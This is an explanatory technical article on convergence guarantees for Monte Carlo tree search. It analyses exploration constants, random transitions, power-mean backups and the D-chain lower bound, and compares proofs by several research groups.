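Each level reduces the exponent $\xi$. At $\eta = 1/2$, with $\alpha = \xi/4$, a node whose actions have exponent $\xi$ gives its parent an average with exponent $\xi/4 - 1$. The theorem requires $\alpha$ to stay above 2 all the way to the root, so the exponent at the leaves must be large enough to allow for these reductions.

Number the levels of choice from 1 at the root to $H$ at the bottom. In the theorem the constants satisfy

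$$\alpha^{(h)} = \eta(1-\eta)\bigl(\alpha^{(h+1)} - 1\bigr).$$

With $\eta = 1/2$, the factor $\eta(1-\eta)$ is 1/4, and rearranging the equation gives $\alpha^{(h+1)} = 4\alpha^{(h)} + 1$. If $\alpha^{(1)}$ must exceed 2, then $\alpha^{(2)}$ must exceed 9, and the next three values must exceed 37, 149 and 597. The leaf exponent is four times the last value, so a tree of depth 5 needs $\xi$ above 2,388. In general, $\alpha^{(H)}$ must exceed $(7\cdot 4^{H-1} - 1)/3$.

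| Depth of tree | $\alpha$ at the lowest level | Leaf exponent $\xi$ | Multiplier $\beta^{1/\xi}$ at the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 37 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 149 | 596 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 597 | 2,388 | 14.8 |

Independent rewards allow any finite $\xi$, but a larger $\xi$ requires a larger bonus. The last column applies Hoeffding's inequality to rewards between 0 and 1. For $\beta/z^\xi$ to lie above $e^{-2z^2}$ for every $z$, the multiplier $\beta^{1/\xi}$ must be at least $\sqrt{\xi/(4e)}$, a minimum that roughly doubles with each extra level. In a tree of depth 5, the bonus at the lowest decision nodes is therefore about 15 times the $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$ in the earlier table. At the depth of 45 that reduced the leaf error to a tenth, the required exponent is about $3\times10^{27}$.

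The multiplier grows even faster higher in the tree. By the proof's formula for $\beta'$, each level's multiplier is at least $2RK(2/\Delta_{\min})^2$ times the square of the one below, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. With two actions ($K = 2$), $R = 1$ and a gap of 0.1, a multiplier of 14.8 becomes at least 350,000 one level up. This suggests that the computing time covered by the theorem is very different from the time a working program takes.

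The choice $\eta = 1/2$ is nevertheless the best within this scheme. It gives the fastest rate and, because $\eta(1-\eta)$ is largest there, the slowest growth of the constants. Choosing $\alpha$ above $\xi/4$ at some levels would preserve more of the exponent, but it would raise $\eta' = 2\alpha/\xi$ above 1/2, and the error would then fall more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$. Shah and colleagues note that other sequences of constants may satisfy the conditions and that they chose theirs to make the analysis cleaner.

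## Does the repaired guarantee survive random transitions?

The repaired guarantee survives random transitions if the transition probabilities are fixed and each action has finitely many possible next states. The error in the estimated value of the root still shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in the number of simulations $n$, and only the constants get worse. The proof needs one more step than in the deterministic case, where each action leads to a single node whose payoffs already satisfy the two conditions (an expected average that converges and a polynomial tail). With random transitions, an action can lead to any of several nodes, and the next payoff comes from one of them at random.

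Shah and colleagues treat random transitions in an appendix by grouping the possible next states of an action into one "meta-node". If the meta-node's payoffs satisfy the same two conditions, the single-node theorem still applies to the state above it, and the induction from the leaves to the root still holds. The whole extension therefore depends on a lemma about one meta-node.

### The transition lemma

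Fix a state and an action that can lead to $M$ next states, and let $p_m$ be the probability of next state $m$. Successive visits to state $m$ return payoffs $X_{m,1}, X_{m,2}, \dots$, all between $-R$ and $R$. Write $\bar X_{m,k}$ for the average of the first $k$ of them and $\mu_m$ for its limit. If the simulator has drawn state $m$ on $N_m$ of the first $n$ tries, the action's average payoff is

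$$\bar Z_n = \sum_{m=1}^M \frac{N_m}{n}\,\bar X_{m,N_m}.$$

Its limit should be $\mu = \sum_m p_m\mu_m$, the weighted average in the Bellman equation.

The induction hypothesis is that each next state satisfies the polynomial tail bound from the deterministic theorem. For every $k \ge 1$ and $z \ge 1$, the total of the state's first $k$ payoffs exceeds $k\mu_m$ by $k^\eta z$ or more with probability at most $\beta/z^\xi$, and the same bound holds for falling short by that amount. According to the lemma, $\bar Z_n$ has a tail bound of this form around $\mu$, with the same $\eta$ and $\xi$ and a larger constant $\beta'$.

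The proof starts by splitting the error in two:

$$n\bar Z_n - n\mu = \underbrace{\sum_m (N_m - np_m)\,\mu_m}_{\text{wrong frequencies}} + \underbrace{\sum_m N_m\bigl(\bar X_{m,N_m} - \mu_m\bigr)}_{\text{wrong averages}}.$$

In the earlier example, action R leads to C (worth 0.9) with probability 0.8 and to D (worth 0.1) with probability 0.2. If D comes up four times in ten tries instead of the expected two, the first sum is $-2 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.1 = -1.6$. The estimate for R is then 0.58 instead of 0.74, even if the planner knows the values of C and D exactly. The second sum covers errors in those two values.

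For the total error to reach $n^\eta z$, at least one of the sums must reach $n^\eta z/2$.

**Frequencies.** Each try of the action draws state $m$ with probability $p_m$, independently of the other tries, so $N_m$ has a binomial distribution and Hoeffding's inequality applies:

$$P\bigl(|N_m - np_m| \ge u\bigr) \le 2e^{-2u^2/n}.$$

Let $u = n^\eta z/(2RM)$. If every count differs from its expected value by less than $u$, the first sum is smaller than $M \cdot R \cdot u = n^\eta z/2$, as required. The exponent $2u^2/n$ equals $n^{2\eta-1}z^2/(2R^2M^2)$, which is at least $z^2/(2R^2M^2)$ for every $n$ because $\eta$ is at least 1/2. By the union bound, the probability that any of the $M$ counts differs from its expected value by $u$ or more is at most $2M e^{-z^2/(2R^2M^2)}$.

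This probability also has a polynomial bound, because the exponential eventually falls below any inverse power of $z$. The inequality $e^{-z^2/(2R^2M^2)} \le B\,(2RM/z)^\xi$ holds for all $z$ once $B$ is at least $(\xi/4e)^{\xi/2}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than that, we can raise it and the induction hypothesis still holds. The frequencies then contribute at most $2M\beta(2RM)^\xi/z^\xi$.

**Averages.** The second sum can reach $n^\eta z/2$ only if one of its $M$ terms reaches $n^\eta z/(2M)$. If $N_m = 0$, the term for state $m$ is zero and cannot reach this threshold. If $N_m = k > 0$, then $k^\eta \le n^\eta$, so the total payoff of state $m$ must exceed its limit by at least $k^\eta z/(2M)$. By the induction hypothesis, with $z/(2M)$ in place of $z$, the probability of this is at most $\beta(2M)^\xi/z^\xi$. (When $z$ is below $2M$, the hypothesis does not apply, but the bound is above 1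 and holds trivially.) The bound is the same for every $k$, so it also holds when $k$ is random. Adding over the $M$ states shows that the second sum reaches $n^\eta z/2$ with probability at most $M\beta(2M)^\xi/z^\xi$.

For $R \ge 1$, the two parts together give

$$P\bigl(n\bar Z_n - n\mu \ge n^\eta z\bigr) \le \frac{\beta'}{z^\xi}, \qquad \beta' = \beta\,2^{\xi+2}R^\xi M^{\xi+1}.$$

The same argument with the signs reversed covers an average that is too low. Cömer and colleagues derive this value of $\beta'$.

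It remains to check that the expected average converges, and how fast. Integrating the tail gives

$$\mathbb E\,|\bar Z_n - \mu| \le n^{\eta-1}\Bigl(1 + \frac{2\beta'}{\xi-1}\Bigr),$$

which requires $\xi > 1$. The constants in the deterministic theorem already guarantee this at every level. With $\eta = 1/2$ the drift is of order $n^{-1/2}$, no slower than the other terms in the single-node theorem, so the rate at the root is unchanged. Cömer and colleagues skip the integral and deduce convergence in expectation from convergence in probability. That is valid for bounded payoffs, but it gives no rate, so the integral in Shah and colleagues' version is worth keeping.

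The rate still holds because the share of tries that lead to D is an average of independent zeros and ones, so its error also shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, as ordinary sampling noise does.

### Where the proof needs independence

The phrase "the same for every $k$" in the second half of the proof depends on an implicit assumption that learning $N_m = k$ does not change the distribution of the first $k$ payoffs from state $m$. None of the three papers that prove a version of the lemma states this assumption.

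For example, if you flip a fair coin and stop as soon as heads outnumber tails, the proportion of heads when you stop is always above one half. After any fixed number of flips, it is one half on average. A bound for a fixed number of flips no longer applies when you stop this way, because the number of flips depends on their results.

In a search tree, the number of visits to a next state does not depend on its payoffs in this way. We can treat each next state as a stack of payoffs prepared in advance. The tenth payoff in C's stack depends on the nine earlier visits to C and on new random numbers below C, but not on how often the simulator has drawn D, as long as the bonus at C uses the number of visits to C and not the total number of simulations. The chance node's draws determine only which stack supplies the next payoff, and they are independent of the stacks' contents. Choices higher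 in the tree affect when the program tries action R again, but not what the $n$-th try returns.

Shah and colleagues allow the $M$ payoff sequences to depend on one another. This is harmless because the union bound holds however the sequences are related. The only independence needed is between the draws and the sequences.

Merging equal states breaks this arrangement. If actions L and R can both lead to C, a program can save memory by keeping one set of statistics for C, which turns the tree into a graph. Visits to C through R then get whatever payoffs the visits through L have left, instead of the first payoffs from their own stack. The program tries L more often when the payoffs at C have been high, so the number of visits through L, and therefore which payoffs are left for R, depends on the payoffs themselves, as with the coin.

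Summing the failure probabilities over all possible values of $N_m$, as the proof for UCB1 does, would avoid the need for independence. But there are up to $n$ such values, and the tail bound has to hold for every $n$ with the same constant, so the extra factor of $n$ would break it. Search on a graph may still converge to the right value, but showing this would need a different proof.

### Three proofs and their constants

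Shah and colleagues proved that the guarantee for Monte Carlo tree search extends to random transitions in the appendix to their 2022 journal article, and Dam and colleagues published a second proof in 2024. Cömer and colleagues cite the 2024 paper among related work, but incorrectly write in their introduction that guarantees were known only for deterministic transitions. The mistake may come from the earlier preprint by Shah and colleagues, which listed the random case as an open question, as Dam and colleagues point out in a footnote.

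Other planners, such as the sparse-sampling planner of Kearns and colleagues, had guarantees for random transitions long before that. Another, published by Chang and colleagues in 2005, also used upper confidence bounds, but it worked depth-first and finished estimating each next state before returning to the action above. Shah and colleagues explain that this makes each node an ordinary stationary bandit, so the problem of drifting payoffs does not arise.

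Cömer and colleagues add an explicit constant. Shah and colleagues show only that a suitable $\beta'$ exists, and they divide the permitted error differently. They allow the count of next state $m$ an error proportional to $p_m$, which is very small for a rare state. As a result, $\beta'$ grows like $(1/p_m)^\xi$ and the exploration bonus like $1/p_m$. To keep $\beta'$ finite across the whole problem, they assume that every positive transition probability is at least some fixed $\varphi > 0$. This also limits the number of next states to $1/\varphi$.

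Suppose there are $M = 3$ next states, one of which has probability 0.01 and value 1, and let $R = 1$. With allowances proportional to probability, the wrong frequencies contribute a multiplier of $(2/0.01)\sqrt{\xi/4e} = 200\sqrt{\xi/4e}$ to the bonus. With equal allowances, as in the proof above, they contribute only $2RM\sqrt{\xi/4e} = 6\sqrt{\xi/4e}$. The need for a minimum probability therefore comes from the method of proof, and a limit on the number of next states is enough.

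Dam and colleagues split the error in another way. They multiply the frequency errors by the current value estimates, and the errors in those estimates by the true probabilities. To control the frequencies they use an inequality that Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 for the *L1 deviation*, the sum of the absolute errors in all the observed frequencies. If $\hat p_n$ is the vector of observed frequencies after $n$ draws, then

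$$P\bigl(\|\hat p_n - p\|_1 \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/(2M)}.$$

Multiplying the L1 deviation by the largest value estimate gives an upper limit on the resulting error in the action's value.

The L1 inequality works better than separate bounds on each frequency when an action has many possible next states. With three next states and 1,000 draws, it puts the L1 deviation below 0.149 with probability 95 per cent. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each frequency and adding the three bounds gives 0.147. With 100 next states, the L1 inequality gives 0.86, while the separate bounds add up to 6.4, which is useless because an L1 deviation cannot exceed 2.

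The second half of this proof is more delicate because the weights are the true probabilities. A next state keeps its full weight even if the simulator has hardly ever drawn it, and its value estimate may then be poor. Dam and colleagues therefore show that each next state has probably received at least half of its expected $np_m$ visits, which makes the constant depend on the probabilities $p_m$ again. The printed union bound for this half also lacks a factor of $M$, but restoring it changes only the constant, not the rate.

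The algorithm that Dam and colleagues describe averages the value estimates as they stood at each past visit, while the lemma uses a combination of the latest estimates for each next state. The two have the same limit, but the proof covers the version with the latest estimates, so a program meant to match the theorem has to update its estimates that way.

| Version | How it bounds the frequency error | What the new constant depends on, besides $\beta$ and the exponents |
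|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Hoeffding, with allowances proportional to probability | Number, probabilities and values of the next states |
| Dam and colleagues | L1 inequality | Number and probabilities of the next states, and the largest value estimate |
| Cömer and colleagues | Hoeffding, with equal allowances | Number of next states and the reward bound $R$ |

### Power means instead of averages

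Dam and colleagues also change how a state's value follows from the values of its actions. The plain average over all visits is too low because of the visits spent on worse actions. Taking the maximum over the actions instead tends to give an estimate that is too high, because it favours whichever action has been lucky so far. A *power mean* lies between the two. If action $a$ accounts for $T_a$ of the $n$ visits and has estimated value $\widehat Q_a$, the backup is

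$$\widehat V_n = \Bigl(\sum_a \frac{T_a}{n}\,\widehat Q_a^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. Suppose the better action has an estimated value of 0.9 and 80 of 100 visits, and the worse one has 0.5 and 20 visits. The estimate is 0.82 for $p = 1$, 0.84 for $p = 2$ and 0.88 for $p = 8$, while the maximum is 0.90.

Random transitions affect only the layer below this calculation. The transition lemma shows that the action values $\widehat Q_a$ have a polynomial tail, and a second theorem shows the same for their power mean. For $p$ between 1 and 2, the parameters and the $n^{-1/2}$ rate are the same as in Shah and colleagues' theorem.

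For $p$ above 2, the guarantee also requires $\xi(1/2 - 1/p)$ to be below 1 at every level, given the parameters that Dam and colleagues recommend for the $n^{-1/2}$ rate. A tree with two levels of decisions needs an exponent $\xi$ above 36, so $p$ must be below 2.12. With five levels, $\xi$ exceeds 2,388 and $p$ must be below 2.002. The guarantee at this rate therefore covers values of $p$ up to 2 and hardly any above it.

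The experiments also favour $p = 2$. Dam and colleagues tested values from 1 to 16 on artificial trees in which an action led to the intended node with probability 0.8 and otherwise to one of the others. The error at the root was smallest with $p = 2$. In their taxi problem, an agent collects passengers on a grid and moves in the intended direction half of the time. With 16,384 simulations per move, the mean reward was 2.94 for $p = 2$, 1.96 for the plain average and 1.66 for UCT. With 512 simulations, UCT came first with 1.03, against 0.63 for $p = 2$. The taxi results are weak evidence for either ranking, because each mean comes from only 20 runs with a wide spread.

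Power means also need non-negative values, which a program can ensure by adding a constant to every reward. This shift does not affect which action is best if all simulations have the same length, but if some can end early, it favours actions that keep the simulation going.

### What one chance layer costs

The exploration bonus contains the factor $\beta^{1/\xi}$, so a larger $\beta$ means more exploration. With Cömer and colleagues' constant, one layer of random transitions multiplies the bonus by

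$$\Bigl(\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\Bigr)^{1/\xi} = 2RM\,(4M)^{1/\xi}.$$

For three possible next states and rewards between $-1$ and 1, the multiplier is $6 \times 12^{1/\xi}$, or about 6 when $\xi$ is large. A worse action also needs more tries before its bonus is small enough to rule it out. At $\eta = 1/2$, this visit threshold grows with the square of the multiplier, so it rises by a factor of about 36 when $\xi$ is large.

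| Exponent $\xi$ | Factor on the bonus | Factor on the visit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.2 | 67 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 41 |
| 148 | 6.1 | 37 |
| 2,388 | 6.0 | 36 |

In the deterministic case, the planner could try a worse action with a gap of 0.1 up to about $400\sqrt n$ times in $n$ visits to the node, leaving out the original multiplier $\beta^{1/\xi}$. With one chance layer, the figure is about $14{,}400\sqrt n$. These bounds limit nothing until they drop below $n$, which happens after 160,000 visits in the deterministic case and about 207 million with the chance layer.

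The factors also compound on the way up the tree. In the deterministic proof, the multiplier at each level is at least a constant times the square of the multiplier one level below. One chance layer raises this minimum by a factor of 36, and two raise it by a factor of $(6 \times 36)^2$, or about 47,000.

Some of this increase comes from loose bounds in the proof. The sum of the wrong frequencies is a sum of $n$ independent bounded terms, so Hoeffding's inequality can bound it in one step, without a separate bound for each count. In the other sum, each next state can have an allowance proportional to $\sqrt{N_m}$ instead of an equal share. At $\eta = 1/2$ and for large $\xi$, these two changes replace $2M$ by $2\sqrt M$. The increases are still substantial and still compound, but with three next states the bonus grows by a factor of about 3.5 instead of 6, and the visit threshold by about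 12 instead of 36.

The published experiments do not use these constants. Cömer and colleagues tested their planner on FrozenLake, a grid game in which every action has three equally likely outcomes, and set the multiplier to 2 because computing the exact constants takes too long. With $R = 1$, their formulas give about 14 even for a single level of decisions. Shah and colleagues also chose one exploration constant for all depths when they tested random problems with 100 states, three actions and three next states per action. The mean of 25 searches approached the correct value, but only after many simulations. These tests show that the method can work with far less exploration than the proof requires, but the theorem does not cover those settings.

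### The conditions

The guarantee for random transitions holds under six conditions, and each has a definite role in the proof.

| Condition | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Fixed transition probabilities | Hoeffding's inequality and the L1 inequality need independent draws from one distribution |
| Finitely many next states per action | The union bounds add up $M$ terms |
| Bounded rewards | One wrong choice can change the total by at most $2R$ |
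| A unique best action at every node | The visit threshold has the gap in its denominator |
| Fixed search depth | The induction needs a lowest level, and every simulation must reach it |
| Full observation | The program needs to know which next state occurred in order to keep separate averages |

The condition on next states is weaker than requiring a finite state space. Shah and colleagues allow a continuum of states, as long as each action leads to only a few of them. But if a robot's position after a move includes Gaussian noise, the simulator practically never returns the same state twice. Each $N_m$ is then 0 or 1, so the averages below the chance node contain at most one sample each and can't converge.

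As in the deterministic case, the theorem of Cömer and colleagues does not cover ties for the best action, because its constants divide by the gap, which is zero in a tie. They nevertheless describe the assumption of a unique best action as being without loss of generality. The theorem is also restricted to a fixed depth, and Dam and colleagues note that working programs sometimes have no depth limit.

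The theorem covers random outcomes only if the planner can observe them once they have happened. This condition of full observation rules out some of the applications that Cömer and colleagues name, such as poker. The theorem lets the planner choose separately in every state, but a poker player cannot see the opponent's cards and has to act the same way in all situations that look alike. If the opponent adapts, the opponent's choices are also not draws from fixed probabilities.

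### Continuous actions and simultaneous moves

The proofs so far assume a finite list of actions, but a steering angle or a motor torque can take any value in a range. HOOT (2011) handles this by repeatedly dividing the range in half. Each piece has its own average and exploration bonus, plus an allowance for how much the value can vary within the piece. The program follows the most promising half at each division until it reaches a small piece, then picks an action from it. HOOT used a logarithmic bonus, so its theory had the same gap as UCT's. In 2020 Mao and colleagues replaced the logarithmic bonus with a polynomial one in POLY-HOOT and proved convergence for deterministic transitions, assuming that the value changes smoothly with the action near its maximum.

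*Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) extended this to random transitions with an algorithm called Stochastic-Power-HOOT. The proof combines the 2024 paper's transition lemma, unchanged, with POLY-HOOT's result for choosing among continuous actions. This works because the lemma does not depend on how the program picks actions above or below the chance node. The state space must be finite.

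The resulting rate is $O(n^{-\zeta})$, with $\zeta$ between 0 and 1/2 depending on the parameters and the depth. The proof sketch obtains $\zeta$ by integrating the tail bound, and the conditions on the constants keep it below 1/6 for one level of decisions, 1/14 for two and 1/30 for three, even with the most favourable choices. At $\zeta = 1/6$, halving the error bound takes 64 times as many simulations, compared with four times as many for a finite list of actions. At 1/30 it takes about a billion times as many. The theorem shows that the search converges, but for trees of any depth it is of little help in deciding how many simulations to run.

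The pseudocode for Stochastic-Power-HOOT also keeps one set of statistics for each state at each depth, regardless of the path that led there. This merges equal states, which the transition lemma does not allow. A program would have to keep separate statistics for each path to match the proof.

Dam tested the algorithm on control problems with noise in the actions, the movements and the observations. On a simulated hopping robot it scored about 13,300, while POLY-HOOT, which has no proof for random transitions, scored 13,231 with a spread of 2,844. The two also scored nearly the same on a humanoid robot. The only large difference was on MountainCar, a problem with sparse rewards, where the new algorithm scored 27.3 and all the others scored close to zero. The continuous noise in the movements and the noisy observations violate two of the six conditions, so the results are some evidence of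 how useful the method is but do not test the theorem.

Games with simultaneous moves need a different rule for choosing actions. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who anticipates it, so a good player has to randomise. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) therefore replaces upper confidence bounds with *regret matching*. For each action, a player keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the strategy actually played. The player then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the positive totals. In a single game with fixed payoffs, the average regret over $T$ rounds falls like $T^{-1/2}$.

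The guarantee is weaker for a whole tree. It relies on an earlier convergence theorem that holds only in the limit of infinitely many simulations, and it requires every node to keep trying random actions with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The remaining error in the limit can be of order $D\varepsilon$ for a tree of depth $D$. Becker and Sunberg also assume deterministic transitions throughout, so their result extends the theory of tree search to two players who act simultaneously but adds nothing to the guarantee for random transitions.

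## How many simulations does the guarantee ask for?

The number of simulations required depends on the constant in the error bound as well as its rate, $n^{-1/2}$. If the bound is $C/\sqrt n$, guaranteeing a root value estimate within $\varepsilon$ takes $(C/\varepsilon)^2$ simulations. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 10,000 simulations if $C = 1$ and ten billion if $C = 1{,}000$. The constant depends on the depth of the tree, the smallest gap and the number of next states per action. In the existing proofs, it is too large for the theorem to give a usable number of simulations. Tests on small problems converge far sooner than these bounds suggest, but on some simple trees upper-confidence-bound rules do need an astronomical number of simulations.

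### Working out n from the theorem

Cömer and colleagues write that anyone who can estimate the smallest gap can calculate the exploration constants, and then a number of simulations that gives a near-optimal solution with a fixed probability. They call this "very powerful in safety-critical domains". Their proof gives a formula for every constant, so the calculation is possible, but they do not carry it out.

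The planner multiplies the bonus $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$ by a factor $b$. In a tree with five levels of decisions, two actions per state, deterministic transitions, payoffs between $-1$ and 1, and a smallest gap of 0.1, the lemma on independent rewards gives $b = \sqrt{\xi/e}$ at the lowest level. With five levels, $\xi$ is about 2,388, so $b$ is about 30, compared with 2 in the FrozenLake experiment.

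With multiplier $b$, the proof allows a worse action up to $(2b/\Delta)^2\sqrt t$ of the first $t$ visits to a node. This allowance exceeds $t$ until the node has had $(2b/\Delta)^4$ visits. With these values, the recursion gives a multiplier of at least $1{,}600\,b^2$ one level up.

| Level of decision | Multiplier $b$ | Visits before the bound limits anything |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (lowest) | 30 | $1.2\times10^{11}$ |
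| 4 | $1.4\times10^{6}$ | $6\times10^{29}$ |
| 3 | $3\times10^{15}$ | $2\times10^{67}$ |
| 2 | $2\times10^{34}$ | $10^{142}$ |
| 1 (root) | $4\times10^{71}$ | $4\times10^{291}$ |

For the first $4\times10^{291}$ simulations, the error bound at the root is larger than 2, which is the whole range of the payoffs. A computer that runs a million simulations per second would take 34 hours to bring a single node at the lowest level past its threshold. If each action has three possible next states, that node needs $1.6\times10^{14}$ visits to pass it, which would take five years.

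Most of this is slack in the proof, and a much cruder method has a far better bound. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) analyses "flat UCB", which treats every complete sequence of actions as one arm of an ordinary bandit. A binary tree of depth 5 has 32 such sequences. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, the paper's formula limits total regret to about 150,000 with 95 per cent probability, however long the search runs. After 15 million simulations, the average regret per simulation is therefore at most 0.01. The method scales badly because the number of arms doubles with each level, but its guarantee is usable at depth 5.

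The formula also requires the smallest gap at any node of the tree, which a designer can't calculate without the state values that the search is supposed to find. Solving the Bellman equations for FrozenLake's standard 4×4 map gives a gap of only 0.014 between the best first action and the next best. On one square, which lies between two holes, trying to move left and trying to move right tie for best, because either action has a one-third chance each of moving the agent into a hole, up one square, or down one square. The smallest gap is therefore zero, and the formula gives no finite $n$ for the problem that Cömer and colleagues use to illustrate it.

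### A chain with its reward at the far end

Is the large number only an artefact of the proof? Coquelin and Munos constructed an environment, the D-chain, to show that it is not. The agent makes up to $D$ decisions. Action 2 leaves the chain with a reward that gets smaller the further the agent has gone. Action 1 continues along the chain, and only an agent that chooses it $D$ times receives the full reward of 1. For $D = 5$:

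```
root --1--> n1 --1--> n2 --1--> n3 --1--> n4 --1--> reward 1
  |          |         |         |         |
  2          2         2         2         2
  |          |         |         |         |
 0.8        0.6       0.4       0.2       0.0
```

This example is deterministic, with only two actions and a moderate smallest gap of $1/D$. It is difficult because every reward the program finds along the chain before the last one is worse than the reward for leaving at once.

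*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected the original proof. Suppose the bonus is $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$, with a multiplier of 1, and the program tries the exit first at each node and prefers it in a tie. Let $m_d$ be the number of visits to node $n_d$ before the first simulation that reaches the reward of 1. In that simulation the program chooses action 1 everywhere, so at node $n_{d-1}$ the index of $n_d$ must be at least as high as the index of the exit.

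The exit at $n_{d-1}$ has an average of exactly $1 - d/D$. The average at $n_d$ is at most $1 - (d+1)/D$, because all the rewards seen beyond that point came from later exits. The bonus for $n_d$ must therefore make up a difference of at least $1/D$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d}} \ge \frac1D, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad m_{d-1} \ge \Bigl(\frac{m_d}{D^2}\Bigr)^2.$$

Each step towards the root divides the number of visits by $D^2$ and squares the result. Dividing both sides by $D^4$ and writing $u_d = m_d/D^4$ gives $u_{d-1} \ge u_d^2$. Repeated squaring produces enormous numbers only if the starting value is above 1.

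Near the end of the chain $u_d$ is far below 1, so the proof needs another argument there. Since the exit has the higher average, the program can prefer $n_d$ only if it has visited $n_d$ no more often than the exit. Hence $m_{d-1} \ge 2m_d$. Starting from one visit to the last decision node, the count at least doubles with each step towards the root until it reaches $2D^4$, which takes about $1 + 4\log_2 D$ steps. From there, squaring takes over, and the result is

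$$n \ge 2^{\,2^{\lfloor D-2-4\log_2 D\rfloor}}.$$

The 2007 version left out this slow start. It summed the exponents of $D$ as $1+2+3+\dots$, although repeated squaring gives $1+2+4+\dots$, and arrived at $10^{156{,}837}$ simulations for $D = 20$. The corrected recursion gives about 520,000, half the number of leaves in a full binary tree of depth 20.

The printed examples in the 2024 correction are also too large. Orseau and Munos give $2^{1024}$ for $D = 25$, apparently because they used natural logarithms in a formula with base 2. The formula as written gives only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ at that depth, less than the $2^{25}$ steps of an exhaustive search. It reaches $2^{1024}$ at $D = 32$, where exhaustive search takes about four billion steps.

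### Logarithmic UCT and AlphaZero's rule

Rules that explore less do worse on the chain. With UCT's bonus $\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$, the same comparison of indices gives

$$m_{d-1} \ge \exp\Bigl(\frac{m_d}{2D^2}\Bigr),$$

so each step applies an exponential instead of a square. Again the growth starts only after enough doublings. Orseau and Munos derive a tower of $\lfloor D - 3\log_2 D - 3\rfloor$ exponentials. At $D = 16$ this is a single exponential, $e^{32}$ or about $8\times10^{13}$, and not the $e^{e^{25}}$ that they print.

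AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, adds $c\sqrt t/(s+1)$ to the average, where $c$ combines a fixed constant with the weight a neural network gives the action. If the network rates both actions equally, the recursion is $m_{d-1} \ge (m_d/cD)^2$. For $c = 2$ and $D = 20$, the formula gives $2^{256}$, but the paper prints $2^{2048}$. The search would find the reward sooner with a network that has learned to favour action 1.

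The closed formulas lose a lot to rounding. Applying the recursions level by level, and doubling wherever that gives the larger number, leads to higher limits:

| Depth $D$ | Leaves of a full binary tree | Bonus $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$ | AlphaZero's rule, $c = 2$ | Logarithmic UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 | $4\times10^{12}$ | $10^{7{,}537}$ |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 520,000 | $5\times10^{107}$ | over $10^{10^{11}}$ |
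| 25 | 34 million | $2.8\times10^{12}$ | $10^{2{,}114}$ | over $10^{10^{11}}$ |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | $2\times10^{314}$ | $10^{157{,}830}$ | over $10^{10^{11}}$ |

At depth 25, the polynomial bonus thus needs at least 80,000 times as many simulations as an exhaustive search. The argument does not show that it needs more simulations than exhaustive search at depths up to 21.

A program can avoid the problem on this chain by marking each exit as finished after one visit, since an exit's reward never changes. It then needs only $D + 1$ simulations. Orseau and Munos point this out and suggest replacing the exits with endless subtrees, which always have more to explore.

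The limits are not tight, especially for short chains. For UCT at depth 10, the recursion proves only that the search needs at least 512 simulations. When Painter and colleagues ran UCT on a chain of that depth, it still recommended taking the first exit for a reward of 0.9. A search that adds a reward for keeping its choices random quickly found the reward of 1 at the end. But when they lowered the final reward to 0.5, this second search recommended continuing along the chain, although the first exit was now the best choice.

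A single misleading reward can make planning much slower than breadth-first search. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) gives an example in which one child of the root gives a reward $\alpha$ below 1, and a reward of 1 lies deep under the other child. To reach the larger reward, AlphaZero's rule with equal weights takes a number of steps proportional to $\alpha^2$ times the square of the number breadth-first search takes. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the larger reward at depth 20, that is about 70 billion steps, compared with two million for breadth-first search.

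### How both bounds can be true

The convergence theorem is consistent with the chain example because the two concern different limits. The theorem applies to a fixed tree as the number of simulations grows. On a chain of depth 32, the program eventually finds the reward, and from then on its average payoff climbs towards 1 at the rate the theorem guarantees. The lower bound concerns how long it takes to find the reward as the chain gets longer. Coquelin and Munos describe this period as a transitory phase before the good long-run behaviour.

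*Agent-UCT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses tree search to choose the steps of language-model workflows. It proves, with a proof checked by computer in the Lean system, that the cumulative regret after $T$ evaluations is at most $A_D\log(T+1) + B_D$ on any finite tree with fixed rewards, though the constants can be large. Its selection rule subtracts a predicted cost from each index, but the theorem still holds if that cost has zero weight, which leaves ordinary UCT with its original logarithmic bonus. The theorem therefore settles a question that the faulty 2006 proof left open, by showing that the logarithmic bonus works in the long run on trees without randomness.

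The chain shows how large the constants in such a theorem must be. At depth 16, every simulation before the first success loses at least 1/16. If UCT tries the exits first and no playout reaches the end of the chain by luck, its regret exceeds $10^{7{,}536}$ by the time it first finds the reward, so $A_{16}\log(T+1) + B_{16}$ must be at least that large. Li and colleagues warn that the constants can grow severely with depth.

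The theorem and the chain result also assume different multipliers for the polynomial bonus. With a multiplier $C$ in front of the bonus, the recursion on the chain becomes $m_{d-1} \ge (m_d/C^2D^2)^2$, and the squaring starts later. With $C = 2$, as in the FrozenLake experiment, the limit at depth 32 is still $3\times10^{26}$. With $C = 10$, the squaring never starts, and the doubling alone gives about two billion. The theorem requires much larger multipliers. Even without noise in the rewards, the multiplier at the second-lowest level must be at least $16D^2$, or 16,384 at depth 32. A program with that much exploration avoids the trap by searching almost uniformly, which takes roughly as long as trying everything.

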